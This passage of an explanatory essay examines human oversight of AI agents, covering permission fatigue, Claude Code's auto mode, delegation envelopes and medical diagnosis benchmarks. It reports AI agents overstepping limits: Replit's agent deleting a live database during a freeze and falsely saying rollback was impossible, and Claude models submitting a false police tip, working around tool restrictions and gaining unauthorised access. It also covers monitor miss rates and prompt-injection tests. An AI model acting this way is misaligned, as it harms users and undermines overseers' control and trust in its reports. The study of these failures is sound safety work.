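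People's catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by following the same 400 people over time as they reviewed AI agents' pull requests in public projects. The study put each person's reviews in order, 11,429 in all. From the first tenth of the reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would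 justify some of the change, but the study did not measure its quality.

### How well the testers represent real users

With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's design raises larger doubts. Testers were probably less careful than real users, because they lost nothing by approving a bad command in a project set up for the study, while a programmer could lose a week's work. They also didn't know the project as well as people know their own, which probably made them less careful too. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes usually look like part of the job.

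An experiment without Anthropic's involvement got a much higher figure. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 American adults who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests, such as buying an airport lounge pass or deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

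These participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone cannot explain Anthropic's 13.6%. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Someone using Claude Code may see hundreds of technical prompts, all for harmless actions. A person's catch rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how the prompts are written and how often an action should be refused.

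Yan's results also show how a person can make an automatic check less effective. Another 44 participants saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but participants approved 46.1% of these, so the catch rate was 53.9%. It would have been 100% if every flagged action had been blocked. Participants probably wanted some of the actions they approved, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do. The 89.6% for Anthropic's testers assumes that either the person or the automatic check can stop a command. If the person can overrule the check, the combined catch rate may be lower than the check's rate alone.

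Anthropic was also studying its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It says that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Its article does not list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones. If there were only a few, the 89% catch rate would be a poor guide to other commands. Blocking everything would also raise the catch rate, so the low false-alarm rate in the earlier test matters as much as the 89%.

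Even so, these doubts are unlikely to reverse such a wide gap for someone who clicks through prompts all day. Willison, who often writes about the risks of coding agents, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is much less certain for an attentive user who gets ten prompts a day about a familiar system.

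### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

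This avoids the artificial setting but does not isolate the effect of the check. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from the rest in experience or in the work they gave Claude. Someone about to change a live database might well have preferred manual approval. If so, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally good at preventing it.

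Anthropic's percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose that 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic sessions each included ten harmful ones, and that the safety systems flagged all ten in both groups. If they flagged 159 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 10/159, or 6.3%. If they flagged 417 automatic sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more that could trigger a flag, it would be 10/417, or 2.4%. These percentages would match Anthropic's even though the two methods were equally safe. The bias could also run the other way and make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is.

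Manual approval also doesn't mean that a person looked at the harmful command, because many users had written rules that approved commands in advance. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so some of the difference between the modes may come from actions that nobody reviewed. To separate these causes, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and count the harm in all their sessions.

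### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may be much better at reviewing aims than actions. If so, they should spend their time on plans and leave commands to the automatic check.

But the figures could also arise if people review both equally well. Leaving aside good proposals that users turn down, the rejection rate is

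share of proposals that are unsuitable × share of those that the user rejects.

If users reject 90% of unsuitable plans and 90% of unsuitable commands, then 43% of plans and 3.3% of commands must be unsuitable. Such a difference is quite possible, because a plan contains many decisions. If each decision independently has a 3.3% chance of being unsuitable, a plan with 17 decisions has about a 44% chance of containing at least one unsuitable decision. Users can also reject a plan as an ordinary part of working out what to build, even if the agent made no mistake.

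People are still likely to be better at judging plans than individual actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who wants a new login page can tell whether a plan would produce one, but may not recognise an obscure option in a command. A plan is also written in ordinary language and comes up for approval once, rather than every few seconds.

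In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers said they most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, or people may fail to notice them.

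Other research suggests caution about relying on plans. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans, so a high rejection rate is not typical everywhere. It also found that people sometimes assumed the agent had followed the approved plan, so they checked the code less carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

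There is no evidence on how often people catch bad plans. Anthropic could measure this by inserting a serious flaw into one plan per session, as it did with commands. If people caught 60% of the flaws, the case for reviewing plans would be strong, but if they caught 14%, the 39% would mostly reflect how often plans need changing.

Approving a plan doesn't remove the need to check commands. "Clean up old branches" is a good aim, and the danger only appears when the agent decides which branches to delete. Reviewing the finished code doesn't reveal such a deletion, because it leaves no trace in the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference.

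When a user does refuse a command, the agent may not know how much they meant to rule out. Someone who refuses to let it delete a folder may want to keep that particular folder, or may object to freeing disk space by deleting folders at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say which they mean. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do what the user didn't want.

### Bainbridge's ironies

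Supervising a machine that is nearly always right was difficult long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied factories and power plants where computers controlled the process and a person stood by in case something went wrong. Designers often automated everything they could and left the rest to the operator, which usually meant watching the computer and taking over in an emergency.

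Experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" may become just as mechanical. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to Claude Code users, though, because they see a stream of requests, almost all harmless, rather than a display that rarely changes.

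Taking over is even harder, because operators who only watch lose the skills they practised by hand and lose track of what the process is doing. Operators on manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for that, and the operator needs more skill than in ordinary running. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. A programmer whose agent returns to manual approval after its twentieth blocked action is in a similar position, because they face the hardest decisions after the agent has worked alone for hours.

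Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in giving decisions to a computer because it makes them better than a person, then having a person check them. If the computer works faster and uses more information than the operator can follow, the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Her argument applies most clearly where the right answer can be fully specified in advance. It applies less to whether a user wanted their branches deleted, which the user knows better than any program.

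Her remedies mostly change the job instead of asking people to try harder. Automatic alarms should watch for rare events, with further alarms in case the first ones fail. Automatic systems should fail obviously rather than quietly compensate for a fault until it is out of control. If a person must check the computer's decisions, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because ordinary work gives them the least practice.

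### Wearing out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and there is far more text to read than anyone can follow. As they come to rely on the agent, they practise the underlying work less and become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

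Mitchell and colleagues raise a possible danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they have not measured it in a deployed agent. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading it and the developer counts the approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries over ones that help people find errors. The next model's users would then have even less reason to look closely.

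Anthropic's experiment is evidence that people lose attention within a session, and the study of pull requests is evidence that scrutiny declines over months. A lasting loss of ability is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in other fields, developers' own accounts and early brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, but none of this directly measures how well experienced users of coding agents catch errors after a year.

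Their remedies include asking for approval less often and more usefully. Software can check whatever doesn't need human judgment, which is roughly what auto mode does. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a reviewer sees how they relate. For important decisions, the system can ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's, because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already read.

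Other remedies change the reviewer's working conditions, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit when the work is approved. A person using Claude Code alone is both the reviewer and the beneficiary, and each refusal delays their own project. Rotation and separate reviewers are realistic for a bank's software team but not for a freelancer.

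Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A firm that did this regularly would learn its own reviewers' catch rate and would not have to rely on the 13.6% from a study of other people. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers straight afterwards that an error was planted should reduce that problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff.

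One recommendation is to train people to recognise their own fatigue and the typical errors of AI, but awareness may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about risks probably doesn't make people review less closely, but this correlation gives little reason to expect that warnings will make them review more closely.

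Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They don't expect better explanations to solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and a fluent one can increase misplaced trust. They also reject the view that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. These arguments support keeping some human oversight, but they don't show that a person should approve every command.

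### Changes to live systems

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic's own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but reviewing one planned change to a familiar database is a different task from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. The reviewer may also know things the checking model has no access to, such as that a server with "test" in its name now handles real payments.

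The benefit of adding a reviewer depends on how many dangerous commands they stop that the check misses. The check would miss about 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the experiment. A reviewer who stopped 5.2% of those 110, as the testers did, would let about 104 through. One who stopped 60%, close to the rate at which Yan's participants blocked excessive actions, would let 44 through. The 60% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the rate for engineers reviewing important changes to their own systems.

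To follow the advice, a team could have the agent prepare the change in auto mode without access to the live system. An engineer who knows that system would then read the full set of commands, confirm that a backup exists and run the change personally. Switching Claude Code back to manual prompts is a poor way to follow the advice because it removes the automatic check and brings back all the routine requests.

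## Agents with real access: written instructions and enforced limits

Withholding the live database's password from an agent protects the database better than telling the agent not to touch it. The instruction works only if the agent remembers it, recognizes that it applies to the next command, and obeys it. Without the password, the agent can't change the database even if it misreads or ignores the instruction.

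### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a programming platform whose AI agent can write an app, run it and manage its database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, tried the agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. He had also instructed the agent in writing to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), it wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

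When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when some database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible account whatever happened. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, as his post in LatestLY shows. A Replit rollback returns the whole development environment, including the database, to an earlier point, according to The Stack. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the damage.

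Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking their code.

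"Categorically" is fair if the agent cannot reach the live database, because an agent that ignores a freeze can then destroy only the development copy. But a finished change still has to reach the live system, and it may contain a command that deletes customer records there. Keeping the development and live databases separate gives a person or a program a chance to examine the change first, and the firm still has to decide who does so and what they look for.

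### Unintended actions on real websites

Models have become far more capable since 2025, but they still sometimes cross limits that people expected them to respect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

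In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October, almost twelve weeks later. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

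The two cases call for different fixes. The request in the Philadelphia case was too loose, because "perform example tasks" covers sending a false tip to the police, which nobody at Anthropic wanted. Clearer wording would help there. In the other case, the model went past a clear stopping point. A browser that cannot submit forms would have prevented both, but it would also have blocked harmless uses such as searching a library catalogue.

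Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This makes incomplete limits risky. If a firm blocks one route to a result but leaves another open, a persistent agent may take the open one, even though the firm meant to rule out the result itself.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring software reliably catches the behaviour. Disconnection removes the opportunity for an unintended action, whereas training only reduces the chance of one. However, it also limits what Anthropic can test, because some of these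 evaluations deliberately gave Claude internet access so that it could attempt real-world tasks. The monitoring software blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Rijo also points out that the report omits the number of incidents and the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how common they were.

Engineers can also believe they have enforced a limit when they haven't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Before such a test starts, somebody should try to open an outside web page from inside the test environment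 and confirm that it fails.

Some models resist misleading text far better than others. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios in which text on a web page or in a tool's output was meant to turn an agent against its user. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, and the rates may differ for other attacks. But if the figures are even roughly right, a firm that relies on the model's own judgment has to test again whenever it changes models, while withholding a password works equally well with any model.

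### Delegation envelopes

A firm that wants to enforce limits first has to decide what the agent may do alone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls this set of actions a delegation envelope. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and stops or passes the matter to someone with more authority outside it. People approve the envelope once rather than each action.

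An action here includes who performs it, on what, with which tool and when. The words of a letter to a customer may be fine as a draft but forbidden as a sent message. If *A* is the set of actions available to the agent, the deterministic envelope is

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}.

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action passes only if it fits what the person asked for (σ), relies on acceptable evidence (ε), follows the permitted procedure (π), and is within the agent's authority (ι).

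The shop that refunded Mei Davis's water bottle could use these tests:

- σ: the customer has asked for a refund and identified the item.
- ε: an order record read in the last 15 minutes shows that the item has arrived and that the shop has not already refunded it.
- π: the customer has entered the correct one-time code, and the money will go back to the original card.
- ι: the refund is no more than $100.

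| Request | Result of the tests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $54.04 water bottle, correct code | Passes all four | The agent pays |
| $96 lamp, correct code | Passes all four, but close to the limit | The agent asks a supervisor |
| $54.04 water bottle, wrong code | Fails on procedure | The agent does not pay |
| $240 desk, correct code | Fails on authority | An employee takes over |

The formula doesn't account for the difference between the lamp and the bottle, because it only sorts actions into those inside the envelope and those outside. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip if the fare rises by no more than 200. They want it to ask about an increase near that cap, but don't define "near". The shop would have to choose its own range, such as $90 to $100.

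Writing the envelope down also doesn't enforce it, so the shop still has to build the four tests into the refund tool, as in the workflow with fixed checks.

Armesto and Kolb suggest a way to measure how much an envelope depends on its wording. Suppose one version of the instructions allows "small refunds" and another allows "minor refunds". The agent pays 100 of a set of test requests under the first wording and 90 under the second, including 85 that it pays under both. That makes 105 different requests, 20 of which it pays under only one wording. The envelope's stability is 1 − 20/105, or about 0.81. A $100 limit in the refund tool would allow the same requests under both wordings, though the model could still misunderstand what the customer wants.

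### When the threshold rises with severity

Some tests need judgment. If a customer sends a photograph of a broken bottle, no simple rule can tell whether it broke in the post or on the kitchen floor. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb define a probabilistic envelope, which contains an action if

Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) | *h*, *K*] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

The left side is the probability that the action passes all four tests, given the conversation history *h* and the firm's rules *K*. *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises.

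They don't say how to choose α, but comparing costs gives one answer. Suppose that a wrong refund loses the whole amount, *R* dollars, and that handing the case to an employee costs $2 and always produces the right decision. If the agent is right with probability *p*, paying directly has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *R*. It is no worse than handing over the case when this is at most $2, which means

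*p* ≥ 1 − 2/*R*.

The agent therefore needs to be 90% sure before it refunds a $20 item, 96.3% sure for the $54.04 bottle and 99.8% sure for a $1,000 sofa. If it is 95% sure that an item broke in the post, it should refund a $20 mug but leave the decision on the bottle to an employee.

Requiring all four tests makes the standard stricter than it may look. An agent that is 98% sure of each test, with independent errors, is only 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% sure that the refund passes all of them, which is too low for the bottle. If code settles the evidence, the procedure and the authority beyond doubt, only what the customer wants is uncertain, so the agent is 98% sure overall and can pay. Using fixed rules for the facts that code can check therefore lets the agent act alone more often.

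The probability also has to be reliable. If the model estimates it, a convincing liar can raise the estimate, so the shop shouldn't treat the model's confidence as proof of identity, however high the threshold. An employee's mistakes would also change the calculation, since handing over a case helps less if the employee approves nearly everything.

Armesto and Kolb propose a framework and ways to test it, but report no new experiments. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops its own agent systems. They acknowledge that a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions. The Australian department could have set an envelope that permitted every Robodebt demand, and the program would have sent people the wrong bills while staying within it.

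### Permission rules in Claude Code

Claude Code already has something close to a delegation envelope. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software outside the model controls whether it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that users and companies can write rules that allow an action without approval, require approval, or deny it. These rules correspond roughly to the inside, edge and outside of the envelope.

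Deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise runs nearly everything without asking, so a company can block a tool without relying on the model to follow the ban or on a tired user to refuse a request. Some actions also have built-in protection. For example, an allow rule can't pre-approve deleting certain critical folders. Another mode, for scripts that run unattended, generally refuses any action that would normally need a user's approval, because no one is there to give it.

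Armesto and Kolb mention more general systems for the same job, including Open Policy Agent and Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. Firms use them to write permission rules as code, separate from the application that makes the request. Armesto and Kolb observe that such rules often leave out what the task means, what evidence is acceptable and whether the method is valid. For example, a rule may correctly permit an agent to delete a branch of a project even when the user meant a different branch.

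### Rules that allow too much

Enforcing a rule reliably doesn't help much if the rule allows nearly everything. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had their own allow rules, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% of active users let the agent run any command, and another 43% let it run any program in Python or a similar language. So almost everyone who had written an allow rule had given the agent nearly unlimited permission.

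Many of these users probably wanted something much narrower. Someone tired of approving the same Python test script may allow every command that begins with "python". But a Python program can also delete a folder or send its contents to a stranger. The rule doesn't check what the program does, which is what the user cares about. In the terms used for invoices, *S* contains the intended test script and a vast number of programs the user would refuse.

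A narrower rule would allow only that script. Even this is not entirely safe if the agent can edit the script first, because it could change the contents and keep the name. A stronger approach is to limit what any program can do when it runs. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running programs, can block access to the network or to files outside the project. The same restriction applies to the test script, an edited version of it, and a program nobody anticipated.

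Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules without changing the user's settings, so those rules apply again as soon as the user exits auto mode.

### Rules that are too strict

Armesto and Kolb use "overclosure" for an envelope narrower than the firm's policy and the risk require. An agent has this problem if it asks before making a trivial, easily reversed change. They propose measuring unnecessary requests for approval together with unauthorised actions, because an agent that always asked would never act without authority but would be useless.

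Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, 100 of which need an employee. A strict rule sends 300 to employees, including 95 of those 100. It lets only five unauthorised refunds through, but the agent could have handled 205 of the requests it sends to employees, more than two-thirds of what they review. The experiment with planted dangerous commands suggests that employees may then pay less attention. If they start approving by habit, some of the 95 will get through as well.

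Strict rules can also lead people to create loose ones, as happened with Claude Code's constant permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A firm should therefore judge a rule by how people work once it is in force, including the exceptions they add.

Some rules are too strict because software can't tell whether an action is safe. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reading files outside the project. When it is on, Claude Code also asks for approval before running commands that are too complicated for it to trace, such as those that change folders more than once, even if they mention no outside file. The precaution is sensible, but it interrupts harmless work. The prompt is unnecessary when the command runs in a sandbox that enforces the block, because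 the sandbox stops outside reads without anyone having to predict what the command will do.

Firms can loosen or tighten an envelope as they learn which requests cause trouble. Armesto and Kolb prove that making one of the four tests stricter, while changing nothing else, never adds an action to the envelope. They warn that this no longer holds when the firm adds a tool, a role or a new kind of action. For example, a shop that lets its refund agent issue gift cards has to check whether the $100 limit covers those too.

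### Harm from permitted steps

A rule that judges one action at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions together. For a sequence of actions, Armesto and Kolb therefore require each action to be in the envelope and the whole sequence to pass a further test, *G*:

*D*\* = {(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) : every *a*ⱼ is in its envelope, and *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) is true}.

For example, a firm may let an employee both draft and approve payments, but forbid anyone to approve a payment they drafted. No rule that covers only drafting or only approving can express this.

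The refund agent has a similar problem with amounts. A customer who returns four $80 lamps separately receives $320, because each refund is below the $100 limit. Salesforce's example of split bank transfers has the same problem. The shop could limit each customer's total refunds over 30 days, but a $100 limit would send an honest customer with four broken lamps to an employee. The shop has to decide how much delay for honest customers it will accept to limit losses from dishonest ones.

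The order of steps can also matter. Suppose the agent may update a customer's email address and send a one-time code to the address on file. If it updates the address first, the code goes to the new address and proves only that the person can read mail there. The identity check passes and the refund is below $100, but the shop may have given a stranger control of the account. *G* could require a successful check through the old address before any change, with an employee handling customers who have lost access to that address.

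Whether a step is harmful can also depend on a fact that isn't in the command. Programmers use the "push" command to send code to a shared project. This is routine when the project is private to the team, but it leaks confidential code if the project is public. A fixed rule that allowed every push would let the leak through, and one that blocked every push would stop ordinary work. Auto mode's checking model now receives information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs.

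Two incidents at Anthropic show why a company may still want a model to judge some actions. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both. A ban on publishing code or assigning roles would have been too broad, since both are legitimate at other times, but the checking model could compare the action with the request.

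That comparison is still probabilistic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and the checking model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The attacks were more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% does not apply to normal use. Even blocking the actions that Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, depends partly on this model. A user's permission does not override these blocks, but the model must first identify the action.

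A company can reduce this dependence by putting a fixed limit behind the checking model. If an agent can connect only to approved company systems, it can't publish a report on a public site even when the checking model misses the attempt. The network limit applies regardless of what the user requested, so it would not have caught the excessive billing role. To prevent that, the company could also block the agent from assigning administrative roles and have an employee handle the few requests that need one.

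## Medical diagnosis: AI alone, physicians alone and both together

A hospital can't specify a patient's diagnosis in advance the way a shop can set a refund limit. The goal is clear, to find the disease that explains the symptoms, but many diseases cause fever or tiredness, and the facts that distinguish them may emerge only if somebody asks the right question or orders the right test. Fixed rules can handle parts of the work, such as raising an alarm when a patient's potassium is dangerously high. The diagnosis itself takes judgment, which a physician, an AI system or both together can supply.

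The correct diagnosis often becomes clear later, from a biopsy or from how the illness develops, so researchers can give old cases to AI systems and physicians and compare their answers with it.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft published a comparison of this kind in *Science* on October 22, 2026. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions, as ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports.

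In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, a physician or AI system starts each simulated case with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and answers only what the physician or system asks. Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the documented one and scores it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

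*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the gatekeeper in more detail. The gatekeeper refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but answers requests for a named blood test. At first, it replied that the result was not available when a test was not in the file. This hinted to the diagnostician that the real physicians had not thought the test worth doing, so the gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

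Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees on the next question or test, or on a diagnosis.

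DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the *Science* paper in which this made a difference. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach bypass surgery and ate little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

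On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for those without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

Most of that lead probably comes from the underlying model rather than the panel. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of the hard cases with only a basic prompt, and the panel raised this to 81.9%. The panel made a bigger difference to cost, cutting the average bill for tests from $7,850 to $4,735. A version with a budget was right 79.9% of the time for about $2,400, less than the $2,963 the physicians spent. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The panel asked about this before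 ordering any tests and solved the case for $795, whereas o3 alone spent $3,431, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, much as fixed steps in customer service helped older models most.

### What the simulation leaves out

The physicians were generalists working alone. A family doctor normally refers a baffling case to a specialist or asks a colleague, and the study did not test specialist teams. The physicians in the 2025 version spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and typed their questions into a chat window. They could not see the patient, so they lacked information that physicians normally use but a language model never had.

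Every patient in the journal cases was also seriously or unusually ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, or how often the system finds a disease in somebody who is well. False positives matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose that 1,000 people see a doctor about persistent tiredness and ten of them have a serious disease. A system that finds eight of the ten, but also wrongly suspects a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, flags about 58 people. About 50 of them don't have a serious disease and may go through unnecessary scans and biopsies. The emergency records are closer to everyday medicine, but they cover people admitted to hospital, so they probably leave out most of those who could safely go home.

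The gatekeeper also gives better information than most patients would, because it understands each question and answers accurately in medical language. To test what happens without that help, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the British public short written scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Some of those consulting a model left out important details, and others did not use the right suggestion when the model made it. The models were from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions, but a system that depends on a patient's own account can still miss what the patient doesn't mention.

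Finally, the judge checks whether the diagnosis is correct, which usually goes together with the patient getting better but doesn't guarantee it. The score partly reflects treatment, since a 4 means that the patient's care would be largely the same, but it doesn't measure whether the tests were painful or risky, or whether the result came in time. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that such benchmarks should assess an agent's reasoning and the safety of its process as well as its final output.

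These omissions cannot explain all of a 47-percentage-point lead, at least over a generalist facing a rare disease without help. The size of the lead among ordinary patients is unknown. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study will begin with triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

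### Adding a physician to the AI

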